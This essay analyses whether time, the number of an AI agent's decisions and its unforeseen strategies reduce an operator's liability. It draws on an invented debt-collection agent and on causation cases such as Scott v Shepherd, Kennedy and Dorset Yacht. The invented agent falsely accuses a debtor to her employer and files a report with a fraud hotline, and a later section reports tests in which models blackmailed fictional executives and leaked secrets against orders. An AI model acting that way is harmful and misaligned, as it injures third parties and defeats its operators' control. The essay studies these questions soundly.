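# Does Elapsed Time and Autonomy Between Deployment and Harm Dilute Operator Responsibility?

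## The question and the legal and moral terms it uses

An AI agent is a software system that plans and carries out actions on someone's behalf, such as sending email, running code or filling in web forms, without a person approving each step. Its *operator* is the person or organisation that sets it running, gives it its task and permissions, and can stop it. If the agent harms an outsider, the operator is an obvious party to blame and sue. But days may pass between the operator's last act and the harm, and the agent may make hundreds of choices in that time. The question is whether the elapsed time and the agent's autonomy make the operator less responsible, legally or morally. The legal and moral answers can differ.

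In an invented case, a firm that sells kitchen equipment has ninety unpaid invoices. It gives an agent the list, a company email account and web access, and tells it to recover as much of the money as it can. Nobody at the firm reads the agent's messages before they go out. One debtor has refused to pay because her oven arrived broken. The agent writes to her employer, falsely claiming that she obtains goods by fraud, and the employer suspends her.

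Three features of this case can change, one at a time, while the harm stays the same. The message might go out in the tenth minute, or on the thirtieth day, after a long wait for a reply. It might follow a single decision by the agent, or four hundred decisions about whom to contact and how hard to press. The agent might take an obvious route, such as emailing the employer's address in the customer file, or one that nobody at the firm had imagined, such as finding the employer's confidential fraud hotline and filing a report there.

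These variations test three claims about dilution:

- **The time claim:** the operator is less responsible the longer the gap between deployment and harm.
- **The decision claim:** the operator is less responsible the more intermediate decisions there are, meaning choices by the agent or by another person after deployment and before the harm.
- **The novelty claim:** the operator is less responsible if the agent used an unforeseen strategy, a way of pursuing the task that the operator did not predict.

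In real incidents the three features tend to occur together, because a month-long run usually contains many decisions and so more chances for an unusual one. Someone who feels that a month's delay excuses the firm may be reacting to the four hundred decisions rather than to the delay.

### Blame, liability and cause

| Term | Meaning | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whoever sets the agent running, gives it its task and permissions, and can stop it | The firm, even if another company built the model |
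| Culpability | Moral blameworthiness, which depends on what a person knew, could have known, intended and controlled | Greater if the manager had seen the agent invent accusations before |
| Liability | A legal duty to pay compensation or undergo punishment, with or without culpability | The firm may owe the debtor her lost wages |
| But-for cause | Something without which the harm would not have happened | Starting the agent, but also the sale of the oven |
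| Proximate cause | A but-for cause that the law treats as close enough to the harm to support liability | Perhaps the firm's failure to review messages; not the sale of the oven |
| Intervening act | An event or decision that comes after the defendant's conduct and contributes to the harm | The employer's decision to suspend her |
| Superseding cause | An intervening act that ends the earlier actor's liability | Perhaps a hacker who seizes the account and writes the accusation |
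| Foreseeability | Whether a reasonable person in the actor's position would have anticipated harm of the relevant kind | Whether a careful credit manager would have expected false accusations |

The debtor could sue for defamation, which has its own fault rules. Negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, is more useful for the general question because it covers many other kinds of harm. A firm can also be liable without being careless. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on AI agents, describes this *strict liability* as a standard that usually applies to abnormally dangerous activities, even when those responsible behaved reasonably. If a legislature extended it to debt-collecting agents, the firm would have to pay even if it had taken every sensible precaution. Its duty to pay would not be evidence that anyone there deserved blame.

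In a negligence case the victim must first prove but-for causation. According to Robertson (2009), this means identifying an injury and a piece of *wrongful* conduct, and persuading the court that the conduct was more likely than not a cause of the injury. Starting the agent was plainly necessary for the accusation, but it may not have been wrongful. If the firm's fault was its failure to review messages, the debtor has to show that a reviewer would probably have caught this one. That is easy when the agent sent one message and harder when a tired clerk would have been skimming the four hundredth. So the number of decisions can weaken a legal claim by making causation harder to prove, without making anyone's conduct better.

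Proximate cause then excludes remote conditions. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), excerpted in *Scope of the Risk* on H2O, a platform for open legal textbooks, the US Supreme Court said that this requirement prevents liability when the causal link is so attenuated that the result is better described as "mere fortuity". "Proximate" has never simply meant "recent", so the word "attenuated" gives the three dilution claims less support than it seems to. Law teachers point out in an H2O casebook that courts impose liability even though the defendant's link in the chain is often not the nearest to the injury in space or time.

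An intervening act does not always relieve the first actor of responsibility. In a Colorado case about a cab company and an injured rescuer, an appeals court noted that even another person's intentional crime does not break the chain of causation if the crime was foreseeable and the harm was among the risks to be expected from the defendant's conduct (recounted in Colorado Judicial Branch, 2024). The employer's suspension of the debtor easily meets this standard, since suspension is a common response to an allegation of fraud. The agent's own four hundred choices are harder to classify, because the rule about other people's decisions, which goes back at least to a 1773 firework case, developed in cases about human beings.

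### Harm within the risk

The clearest modern statement of where liability stops is section 29 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can sue. A Restatement summarizes US common law, the law that judges build up case by case. It is published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and it persuades courts but does not bind them. Its drafters work from decided cases rather than moral theory. In *Of Immanence and Lizard Lips* (2022), Reporters who worked on the Third Restatement insist that questions such as whether children may sue their parents are answered in the case law, "not in Kant". A Restatement rule is therefore good evidence of how judges limit liability but much weaker evidence of who deserves blame.

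*New Duty and Causation Analysis* (Reynolds and Scales, 2010) reproduces the text of section 29 of the Restatement. Under that section, a person is liable only for harm that arises from "the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious", meaning the dangers that made the conduct wrong. The drafters wanted this wording to replace "proximate causation", a phrase the Restatement criticises as a "poor one" (Garmisa, 2021).

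To apply the test, a court asks why the conduct was careless, and then whether the harm that occurred was of the sort that made it careless. Suppose the conduct was careless because an unsupervised agent with an email account and an instruction to press debtors might tell damaging lies about them. The debtor's suspension was a harm of that sort. Now suppose that the employer's personnel manager reads the agent's email while driving and hits a cyclist. The firm's carelessness is still a but-for cause of the cyclist's injuries, but nobody would give danger to cyclists as the reason it is careless to leave a collections agent unsupervised. The cyclist's injuries therefore lie outside the risk, even if they happened within a minute of deployment.

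Iowa's Supreme Court adopted the test in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009). As Sloven (2015) describes it, the finder of fact, usually a jury, decides whether the harm was among the foreseeable risks that made the conduct negligent. The wording of the test includes neither elapsed time nor the number of steps. The defendants in *Thompson* had left parts of a dismantled trampoline in their yard. Weeks later a storm blew one of them onto a road, and a driver swerved and crashed. The weeks that had passed and the intervening storm did not settle the case in the defendants' favour.

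Novelty is harder to assess, because the outcome depends on how broadly the court describes the risk. The report to the fraud hotline falls within the risk that "the agent tells third parties damaging lies about debtors", however surprising the route, but it may fall outside the risk that "the agent emails the wrong person". The debtor's lawyer will argue for the broad description and the firm's lawyer for the narrow one, and section 29 contains no formula for choosing between them. The novelty claim dates back to at least 1850, when Baron Pollock, an English judge, wrote that no defendant should answer for "consequences which no reasonable man would expect to follow" (quoted in Owen 2009). Pollock's wording leaves the same difficulty, since a reasonable man might expect the agent to lie about a debtor but not to send the lie to a fraud hotline.

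### Control and knowledge

Moral philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. The person must have had enough control over what happened, and must have known, or been in a position to know, what their conduct might lead to. Each variation on the invoice case seems to weaken at least one of these conditions.

A long delay does not necessarily weaken either, even though the manager who clicked "start" a month ago feels remote from today's message and events a month ahead are hard to predict. The firm can stop the agent on the twenty-ninth day as easily as in the ninth minute, and by then it has had more chances to look. The manager may not have had time to open the log by the tenth minute. If she has ignored it for a month and the agent left warning signs there, the longer gap makes her more culpable.

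The number of decisions mainly affects the firm's control. Nobody at the firm chose message 400, which depended on the earlier messages and the replies to them. But the firm kept more general control, because it set the permissions and could have required approval before the agent wrote to anyone but the debtor. The number of decisions also affects the firm's knowledge. When the agent sends more messages without review, the firm knows less about each one and can hardly predict which will go wrong, but it has more reason to expect that at least one will. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each message has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious falsehood. The chance of at least one serious falsehood is 0.1% for one message and 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 33%, for four hundred.

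An unforeseen strategy does not change how much control the firm had, but it weakens the claim that the firm knew enough to be blamed. How much it weakens that claim depends on how specifically the firm must have been able to foresee what happened, a problem section 29 also raises. Blame may require that the firm could have foreseen the use of the hotline, or only that it could have foreseen a false accusation by some route.

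In all three variations, a critic of the firm can point to the day of deployment, when the firm had full control and could have thought about the risks. Philosophers call this *tracing*, which means basing blame for a later event on an earlier choice. Tracing fails if the risk was not foreseeable at that earlier time either. If it fails and nobody else meets the conditions for blame, the result is a *responsibility gap*, which philosophers have debated mostly in connection with autonomous weapons.

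Some policy analysts think that autonomy should reduce the operator's share of responsibility. Interface proposes five levels of agent autonomy, with liability largely on the user at the lowest levels and increasingly on developers and providers at the highest. It bases this on the UK's law on self-driving cars, under which the person in the driving seat is not responsible for how the car drives itself. The analogy fits the invoice firm poorly because the occupant of a self-driving car did not write its instructions or decide what it could access, whereas the firm chose the task, gave the agent access to the email account and chose not to review its work. Interface partly accounts for this difference by also recommending duties of care for users that cover how they configure their agents. Its proposal moves responsibility from one party to another, but gives no reason to think that the total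 shrinks.

### How long agents run without a person stepping in

Most agent activity is still far shorter than thirty days. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports how long turns lasted in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, counting a turn from when the agent started work to when it stopped for any reason. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

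Supervision changes as people gain experience. New users let Claude Code run with no manual approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so many of them are probably still watching. Across Anthropic's wider customer traffic, 73% of agent actions appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which is close to what the invoice agent routinely does.

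Later data from OpenAI show heavier use. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) measured how long Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, was active for each user. On 11 June 2026 the median OpenAI employee had it running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, a total that counts agents working in parallel separately. Because these are daily sums, they do not show the length of any unsupervised run, a stretch in which no person reviews or approves the agent's steps. The method also leaves out non-interactive jobs and pauses of more than 30 minutes, so it would count almost none of the time if an invoice agent waited a week for a reply.

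People still often step in when AI agents work on long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of tasks of two to four hours without human help.

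The evaluation group METR publishes much-quoted "time horizons", the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which an agent succeeds with a given probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that this measures difficulty, not how long an agent can act alone, and that values above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. Time horizons are relevant to foreseeability because they indicate how likely an agent is to fail at a long task. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises METR's estimates for the best public models of early 2026 as about 12 hours for a 50% chance of success, but only about an hour and a half for 80%. Newer models do better, and METR's tasks are mostly technical, so the numbers do not carry over directly to debt collection. Still, an operator who hands over a very long task has had public warning that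 something may go wrong.

None of these measurements covers a run of thirty days, but engineers are already building agents to run that long. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (2026), a software guide from November, covers agents for tasks that take days or weeks and lists among their problems that circumstances can change while an agent waits. In the invoice case, the debtor might settle her bill on the twelfth day, and the agent, working from the original list, might still denounce her on the thirtieth. The delay would then help cause the harm, and a careful operator could have predicted this on the first day.

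## The firework case of 1773: when another person's decision breaks the causal chain

In *Scott v Shepherd* (1773), judges had to decide whether two people's decisions broke the causal chain between a reckless act and an injury. Quimbee's *Scott v. Shepherd*, a case summary for law students, dates the events to 28 October 1770. Shepherd threw a lit squib, a small firework filled with gunpowder, into the crowded market house at Milborne Port in Somerset. It landed on the stall of Yates, who sold gingerbread. A bystander named Willis snatched it up and threw it across the market to protect himself and Yates. It landed among the goods of another trader, Ryal, who also threw it away. It hit Scott in the face just as it exploded and put out one of his eyes.

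Scott sued Shepherd and the jury found for Scott. Three of the four judges who then considered the case agreed with the result. Justice Nares thought anyone who does an unlawful act must answer for what follows from it, and compared Shepherd to a man who turns a mad ox loose in a crowd. Willis and Ryal had changed the squib's direction, but in his view they had added "no new power of doing mischief".

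Chief Justice De Grey paid more attention to the two men in the middle. He did not deny the argument that "the intervention of a free agent will make a difference", but he answered that Willis and Ryal were not free agents, because they acted "under a compulsive necessity for their own safety and self-preservation". He therefore treated their throws as a continuation of Shepherd's. On that reasoning, adding more frightened traders to the chain would have changed nothing. Courts no longer apply Nares's broader rule in negligence law, where they now limit liability to harms within the risk, but they still ask De Grey's question of whether the person in the middle was free.

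The fourth judge, William Blackstone, dissented, mainly over the form of the lawsuit. Witt and Tani explain in *Introduction to Unintentional Torts* that English plaintiffs had to fit their complaint into a fixed category, such as trespass for direct injuries or "case" for indirect ones. They quote a judge's 1726 illustration of a man throwing a log into the road. Anyone the log hits can sue in trespass, but anyone who later trips over it must sue in case. Scott had sued in trespass, but Blackstone thought the squib was like the log lying in the road, since it had come to rest on Yates's stall before Willis touched it. He added that, as far as he could then judge, an action on the case would have succeeded against Shepherd.

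Blackstone disagreed with De Grey about Willis and Ryal, whom he called "two successive rational agents". He thought they had overreacted, and that Ryal was the right person for Scott to sue in trespass. He also worried about cases where many people intervene. He imagined a man tossing a football into the street, where a hundred people kick it about before it breaks a tradesman's window, and asked whether the tradesman could sue the man who first produced the ball.

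Blackstone's football example is an eighteenth-century version of the decision claim. It is persuasive, but it depends much more on the kickers' freedom than on their number. A football is harmless, and the hundred people kick it because they want to. If a single passer-by picked up the ball and aimed it at the window, the man who brought it would have as good a defence as he had after a hundred kicks. But if a hundred traders, each afraid for his eyes, passed along a squib with a very long fuse, Shepherd would still be liable by De Grey's reasoning.

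### An unwitting child and a drug user's choice

In *R v Michael* (1840), the last person in the chain was a child. Catherine Michael wanted to kill her nine-month-old son. LexPlug's summary of the case, which is filed under another case's title, *People v. Acosta*, describes how she gave his nurse about an ounce of laudanum, a liquid form of opium, saying it was medicine and telling her to give him a teaspoonful every night. The nurse believed he did not need it. According to Legum's *R. v. Michael*, the nurse left the bottle on the mantelpiece, where another child found it and gave some to the baby, who died. The court treated the poisoning as the mother's own act. Lawyers call someone in that child's position an *innocent agent*, meaning a person through whom another acts and who is not responsible.

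The mother was held responsible even though two people's choices came between her and the death, and the poison reached the baby by a route she had not planned. The case is good authority that an intermediary who cannot understand the act does not relieve the person behind it of responsibility. It is weaker evidence against the novelty claim, because the mother intended the death and the court therefore had little reason to care how the poison arrived, whereas most operators of AI agents intend no harm.

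By contrast, a single decision broke the causal chain in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). *Causing trouble* (2007), a post on a New Zealand criminal law blog, reproduces the agreed facts. Kennedy visited a hostel room where Marco Bosque was drinking and wanted something to make him sleep. Kennedy told him to take care not to go to sleep permanently, then prepared a dose of heroin and handed him the syringe. Bosque injected himself, gave the syringe back and died. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter, but the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, quashed the conviction.

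The Lords had to decide when a supplier is guilty of manslaughter if someone else freely injects the drug and dies of it. The Court of Appeal's *R v Burgess* (2008) repeats their answer: "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult never." Kennedy's remark about not waking up suggests he had seen the danger, and hardly any time passed between his act and Bosque's. Neither point was enough to make him the cause of the death. The Lords quoted the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who wrote that urging a person to do something may make the act much more likely, but does not cause it the way a stove makes a kettle boil.

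They also relied on *Causation in the Law*, by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Its principle is that the "free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first actor of criminal responsibility if the second person means to exploit the situation and is not acting in concert with the first. The exceptions are cases where the second person fails one of these conditions.

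| What the second person's act must be | When it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Threats, emergency, necessity | Willis and Ryal throwing the squib |
| Deliberate | Reflex or accident | Someone who flinches from a flame and knocks over a lamp |
| Informed | Deception or mistake | A nurse who gives laudanum believing it to be medicine |
| The act of a responsible person | Childhood, serious mental disorder | The child who gave the laudanum |
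| Independent of the first actor | The two act together | Two people who jointly give an injection |

When a person dies after injecting a drug, whether someone who helped is guilty of manslaughter in English law can depend on how far the helper took part in the injection itself. Rogers held a belt around his friend's arm while the friend injected himself, and the Lords in *Kennedy* later said that his manslaughter conviction was wrong. In *Burgess*, Jeffrey Byram found a vein in his friend's arm and laid the needle against the skin. By Byram's account, the friend then pressed the plunger. The Court of Appeal quashed Byram's conviction because he had pleaded guilty on a mistaken view of the law, but it thought that a jury could have convicted him of jointly administering the drug.

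*Kennedy* settles only who caused a death, so a moral critic can accept that the injection was Bosque's own act and still blame Kennedy for handing heroin to a man who had been drinking. Much of the decision's appeal comes from respect for an adult's choices, and Bosque chose to risk his own life. The debtor in the invoice case took no such risk, so the firm cannot directly rely on that principle against her.

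### When the intervening act is the danger itself

In civil law, a careless defendant can be liable even when another person freely chose to do the harm. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970), trainees from a borstal, an institution for young offenders, were on an exercise on an island in Poole Harbour. The three officers ordered to keep them under control went to bed instead. Seven trainees escaped that night, took a yacht and ran it into another, which they then boarded and damaged further. The second yacht's owner sued the Home Office, the government department responsible for the officers. The case reached the House of Lords before any trial, so the judges assumed that the owner could prove these facts and decided only whether the Home Office could be liable. A majority held that it could.

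The Home Office argued that no one is responsible for the wrongs of another adult who is not their servant or representative. Lord Reid replied that the claim made the officers responsible for their own carelessness rather than for the trainees' acts. They knew or should have known, he said, that this carelessness would probably lead to damage of this kind. All the escapers had criminal records, five had escaped from borstals before, and the harbour was full of boats. Stealing one and steering it badly was "the very kind of thing" that the officers should have expected.

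Lord Reid set a strict test for such claims. He said that where every link in the chain is inanimate, it is enough that the kind of damage was foreseeable. Where one link is a human action, other than an instinctive reaction, the action must have been "something very likely to happen". He used a lottery to show the difference between foreseeable and likely. It is foreseeable that a ticket-holder may win, but nobody would call winning the probable result of buying a ticket. If the human action was likely enough, he thought it did not matter whether it was innocent or criminal.

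*Dorset Yacht* and *Kennedy* are compatible. Hart and Honoré recognised that a person can be liable for giving someone else the opportunity to do harm, if they had a duty to guard against that harm. The officers' job that night was to restrain the trainees, so the trainees' free choice could hardly excuse the officers.

American courts have reached similar results with more elaborate rules. Section 442 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1965, contains six considerations for deciding whether an intervening force is a superseding cause. They include whether the force produced a different kind of harm, whether it looks extraordinary in hindsight, whether it arose independently of the situation the defendant created, and how culpable any third person was. The number of intervening acts is not on the list. Three later sections deal with particular kinds of act:

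- **Section 447** covers a third person's negligence. It does not relieve the defendant if the defendant should have realised that someone might act that way, if a reasonable observer would not find the act highly extraordinary, or if it was a normal response to the situation and not extraordinarily careless.
- **Section 448** covers intentional torts and crimes. These do relieve a defendant who merely created the opportunity, unless the defendant realised or should have realised that someone might take it.
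- **Section 449** covers cases like *Dorset Yacht*. If the likelihood of the third person's act is one of the hazards that made the defendant negligent, the act does not prevent liability, even if it is a crime.

Section 433 gives the decision claim some limited support, because it allows a court to weigh the number of other contributing factors when it asks whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The American Law Institute dropped that test from the Third Restatement, whose section 34 replaces most of the earlier detail with one rule. When "a force of nature or an independent act" also causes the harm, courts apply the harm-within-the-risk test of section 29. A court using this rule would not have to decide whether an AI agent is more like a storm or a burglar, because the same test applies to both.

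### Where an AI agent fits

English courts cannot avoid the classification so easily, because Lord Reid's test is stricter when a link in the causal chain is human. The classification also matters for judging whether the operator's intuitive excuse, "the agent decided, not us", has any merit.

If the agent is a tool, no act has intervened. Its four hundred choices are part of how the firm's tool works, and the accusation is the firm's act, just as a shot is the act of whoever fires the gun. Some lawyers start from this position. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability*, a law firm's commentary, sees no difference between AI and any other tool or product when a court considers how far up a supply chain liability should extend. Unlike a gun, though, an agent can choose its target. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that recommends law reform in England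 and Wales, gives the example of an agent told to plan and book a holiday. The agent breaks the goal into steps, picks the destination and makes the bookings. The traveller chose to take a holiday but did not choose the hotel, just as the invoice firm chose to recover debts but did not choose to contact the employer.

An animal is a closer match because it starts its own movements. Nares's ox chose whom to charge, and nobody thought that this excused the man who let it loose. Even Blackstone, who took a broad view of what counts as a free agent, described a released beast as an instrument in its owner's hand. The person who releases an animal has seldom predicted its exact path, and an operator is in much the same position. But the ox was not acting on its owner's behalf, whereas the invoice agent wrote to the employer on the firm's instructions, to collect money for the firm. The firm is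 therefore more closely connected to the accusation than the ox's owner is to a trampled bystander.

Like the child who gave the laudanum, the agent can take instructions and choose how to carry them out, but a court will not hold it responsible. The reasons differ, though. The law excuses young children because they are immature, while an agent may have far more information than its operator about debt collection, defamation and the debtor herself.

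The comparison with a deceived person fits some failures very well. An agent that denounces the debtor after she has paid, because nobody updated its list, is acting on false information that the firm supplied. It is in the position the nurse would have been in if she had believed the mother and given the dose. But when the agent invents an accusation, nobody has deceived it. An outsider might also deceive the agent, such as by planting a forged document on a web page it is likely to read. The outsider is then a free adult using the agent as an innocent agent, and the case against the firm looks like *Dorset Yacht* because the debtor would have to show that the firm should have guarded against this sort of tampering.

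### Could the agent itself be the free actor?

A lawyer for the invoice firm might begin with Williams's kettle example and argue that the firm gave the agent a goal, and the agent considered its options and picked one, much as a person does after hearing advice. If the agent had drafted a plan and consulted the customer file, the lawyer could add, its act was deliberate and better informed than anything the firm could have done that day. Nobody threatened the agent, and no emergency forced it to act.

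The lawyer could add that some systems act against orders. The Law Commission describes tests in which a developer gave 16 advanced models email access and sensitive information in a simulated business. Some of them blackmailed fictional executives or leaked secrets to fictional competitors, even after being expressly told not to. If an agent does what its operator has forbidden, it seems strained to call the act the operator's own. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* reports that, according to the Commission, defendants might similarly argue that an unpredicted output is an intervening cause that breaks the chain.

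If courts accepted the argument, firms could avoid liability for work by delegating it to an AI agent. A firm that read and approved every message would be answerable for the accusation, because approving it would make it the firm's own, but a firm that removed the approval step could say that the agent had decided alone. That second firm would usually have to pay if a human employee had written the letter on the job. The debtor would have nobody else to sue at the firm's end of the chain, since the agent owns nothing and no court can order it to pay.

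That result gives judges a good reason to resist the argument, but it does not prove the argument wrong. One common reply is that an AI system is not a legal person. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* covers a draft in which an expert panel on English law takes the view that liability must therefore fall on people and companies. This is correct but incomplete, because an extraordinary storm is not a legal person either and can still be a superseding cause. A storm makes no free choices, so it relieves a defendant only because it was abnormal. If an AI agent also counts as a non-person, it could help the firm only if its conduct was surprising enough, and the decision claim would reduce to the novelty claim.

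Another reply is that an AI agent cannot take over responsibility from the operator as a free adult who intervenes can. Williams wrote that the perpetrator's guilt pushes the accomplices "into the background". On Blackstone's view of the squib case, Scott could have recovered his damages from Ryal. An AI agent has neither guilt nor money. This reply would be weaker if a legislature gave AI systems legal personality and required them to carry insurance. The Law Commission raises legal personality as a "potentially radical" option and says that current systems may not be advanced enough to warrant it.

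Hart and Honoré also require the free actor to exploit the first person's situation without acting in concert with that person. The invoice agent fails this condition because it was pursuing the firm's goal with the firm's email account. An agent that defied its instructions fits the condition better, but under *Dorset Yacht* and section 449 the firm could still be liable. The trainees in *Dorset Yacht* were human beings acting against the wishes of everyone in charge of them, and the Home Office could still be liable because their misconduct was the reason for supervising them. Published tests in which models disobey orders therefore help the defence argue that the agent acted on its own, but they also support the claim that a careful firm would have supervised it.

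The philosopher Michael Moore goes further and rejects the idea that a later choice can cut off an earlier cause. California's legislature has barred the defence that an AI acted autonomously. England has no such statute, but it has a final statement from the same expert panel, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) dates the statement to 7 July 2026. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues on the drafting team, confines it to harms that nobody caused deliberately.

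According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the panel thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. That may help an operator who only bought the system. But the panel's view seems to conflict with the idea that an autonomous choice breaks the causal chain, because the developer is further back in the chain than the operator. Mishcon de Reya notes that such a break could free the developer from liability too. The panel also warns, according to the Law Gazette, that "liability gaps" may appear where claimants cannot prove causation after an autonomous system has made the decision.

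If an English court nevertheless put the agent in the same class as human intermediaries, Lord Reid's stricter test would apply, and the firm would be liable only if a damaging lie was very likely. On the earlier illustrative figures, a serious falsehood has a 33% chance of appearing in four hundred messages, which makes it foreseeable but hardly "very likely". After three thousand messages, the chance is about 95%. So a longer series of unreviewed decisions would weaken the firm's defence even under the classification that favours it most.

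## Deaths years after the injury: what the passage of time does by itself

For several centuries, under English law, nobody could be guilty of murder or manslaughter if the victim of an attack died more than a year and a day after the injury. Parliament abolished this rule in the *Law Reform (Year and a Day Rule) Act 1996*, which defines it as a presumption about cause. Once the period had passed, a court had to treat the attack as not having caused the death, whatever the evidence.

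The rule's history gives little support to the claim that time by itself reduces responsibility, though the rule looks like a precedent for it. According to Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's summary in the US Supreme Court decision *Rogers v. Tennessee* (2001), the rule probably began in the 13th century as a deadline for starting a private murder action, known as an "appeal of death". By the 18th century, it also covered public prosecutions. The usual justification was that medieval medicine could not prove that an old wound had caused a recent death. On that view, a long delay was a reason to distrust the evidence but had no bearing on how wicked or dangerous the attack had been.

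As medicine improved, the fixed period began to produce strange results. The Hong Kong Law Reform Commission's *The Year and a Day Rule in Homicide* (1997) gives the example of an attacker who escapes a murder charge because a life-support machine kept the victim alive for 13 months. The Gibraltar Court of Appeal's *In re Att.-Gen.'s Ref. (No. 1 of 2013)* recounts a murder trial over an assault as recent as 2008, in which the judge ordered acquittals because the victim had survived beyond the fixed period.

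In *Rogers*, the victim died 15 months after the stabbing. Wilbert Rogers stabbed James Bowdery in the heart with a butcher knife on 6 May 1994. Bowdery's heart stopped during surgery, and although the surgeons revived him, the lack of oxygen had ended his higher brain functions. He lay in a coma until 7 August 1995, when he died of a kidney infection, a common complication in comatose patients. Nobody disputed the medical examiner's evidence linking the death to the stabbing.

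A jury convicted Rogers of second-degree murder. Tennessee's Supreme Court then abolished the year-and-a-day rule and applied the change to his case. The US Supreme Court upheld that decision by five votes to four, with the justices disagreeing over whether a court could fairly change the rule after the stabbing. Rogers offered no good reason for keeping the rule itself.

When the British Parliament abolished the year-and-a-day rule in 1996, it included a precaution for old injuries. A homicide prosecution needs the Attorney General's consent if the injury came more than three years before the death, or if the defendant already has a conviction connected with the death. According to Hansard (1995), the official record of Parliament, the Home Secretary, Michael Howard, expected abolition to bring "difficult decisions for prosecutors in some cases". A long delay used to rule out a homicide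 prosecution automatically, but now a senior law officer considers the individual case.

### Forty-one years between a shooting and a death

On 27 November 1966, William Barnes shot Walter Barclay, a 23-year-old police officer, while trying to break into a hair salon in Philadelphia. The shooting paralysed Barclay, and Barnes served 16 years in prison for it. Barclay died in August 2007, aged 64, of a urinary tract infection and blood poisoning. Prosecutors charged Barnes with murder, and in May 2010 a jury acquitted him.

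Both sides accepted that Barnes had fired the shots. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Man not guilty in cop's death 41 years after shooting* (2010) reports that the prosecutor, Edward Cameron, made a but-for argument that without the bullet, Barclay would never have been in the three car accidents and two wheelchair accidents he later had. The defence lawyer, Samuel Silver, argued that those accidents had helped to wreck Barclay's health. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Jury acquits man of murder in 1966 police shooting* (2010) reports that Silver also pointed to signs of neglect. Hospital records noted Barclay's complaints that his live-in carers had confined him to his room, left him unwashed and fed him so little that he developed scurvy. He contracted incurable bedsores and died four years after moving to a nursing home.

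Cameron's argument is strong for the wheelchair accidents, since Barclay would not have needed a wheelchair if he could still walk. It is more speculative for the car accidents, which might have happened even if he had not been shot. He probably would not have needed carers without the shooting, but how they treated him was their own choice, and their neglect might count as a superseding cause.

All these difficulties come from events during the 41 years. Bowdery spent his 15 months in a coma, so there was little else to blame for his death. If Barclay had lain unconscious for 41 years and then died of an infection, Silver would have had far fewer other causes to suggest. James Strazzella, a law professor whom Temple University (2010) quoted after the verdict, called the prosecution "a tough sell" because of the 40 years and "the things that can happen" in them.

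The acquittal is weak evidence of what the jurors thought about time, because they gave no reasons. Cameron suggested that "the time element" may have been too much for them, but he also suspected that they knew Barnes had already gone to prison for the shooting. A prosecution witness had accidentally mentioned his "prosecution and conviction". Some jurors may have thought that 16 years was enough. Dean reports in *Phila. man not guilty in officer death, still could face jailtime* that Cameron had not changed his mind about the cause of death. In England, the prosecution would have needed the Attorney General's consent, both because of the age of the injury and because of the earlier conviction.

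There is a serious argument that Barnes, frail at 74, deserved less punishment than he did four decades earlier, when he was a burglar of 30 and fired the gun. Allen Hornblum, an author who had supported his parole, described him as reformed. But this argument depends on how much a person has changed, and the manager who started the invoice agent is unlikely to have changed much in thirty days.

Doubt about causes may also help an AI operator less than it helped Barnes. If the agent keeps a full log, the debtor's lawyer can trace the accusation through every message and search that led to it. A thirty-day run might then be easier to reconstruct than an afternoon of unrecorded phone calls. Without a log, the debtor may be unable to show which of the firm's failures led to the accusation, and the firm would benefit from its own poor record-keeping.

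### Lapse of time in negligence cases

American negligence law once treated elapsed time as a separate consideration. Section 433 of the Second Restatement lists three considerations: the number of other contributing factors; whether the defendant set off a force that was still operating when the harm occurred, or only created a situation that was harmless until something else acted on it; and "lapse of time".

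A long delay does not by itself break the causal link, however. In *Alvarez v. Telemechanics, Inc* (2003), New York's Appellate Division cited a comment on section 433 for the principle that "a mere lapse of time, no matter how long", does not prevent conduct from being the legal cause of a harm. A truck had backed into a column supporting a warehouse roof, and another company had agreed to install a temporary support and make a permanent repair later. Seven weeks after the collision, on the day planned for the permanent repair, the roof collapsed on people working in the warehouse. The truck's owner argued that the temporary repair and the delay had broken the causal link. The court refused to dismiss the case and left the cause of the collapse for a trial.

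Yet in the Superior Court of Pennsylvania's *American Truck Leasing, Inc. v. Thorne Equipment Co* (1991), the defendant escaped liability for harm that occurred only a day after the fire that led to it. The fire had started in rubbish that she had allegedly allowed to pile up in an empty building, and it spread across a narrow street and damaged an elevator shaft. The next day, a contractor began demolishing the shaft, and part of it fell on a neighbouring company's buildings and vehicles. The judges held that the rubbish was "too far removed factually and chronologically" from the damage to the company's property.

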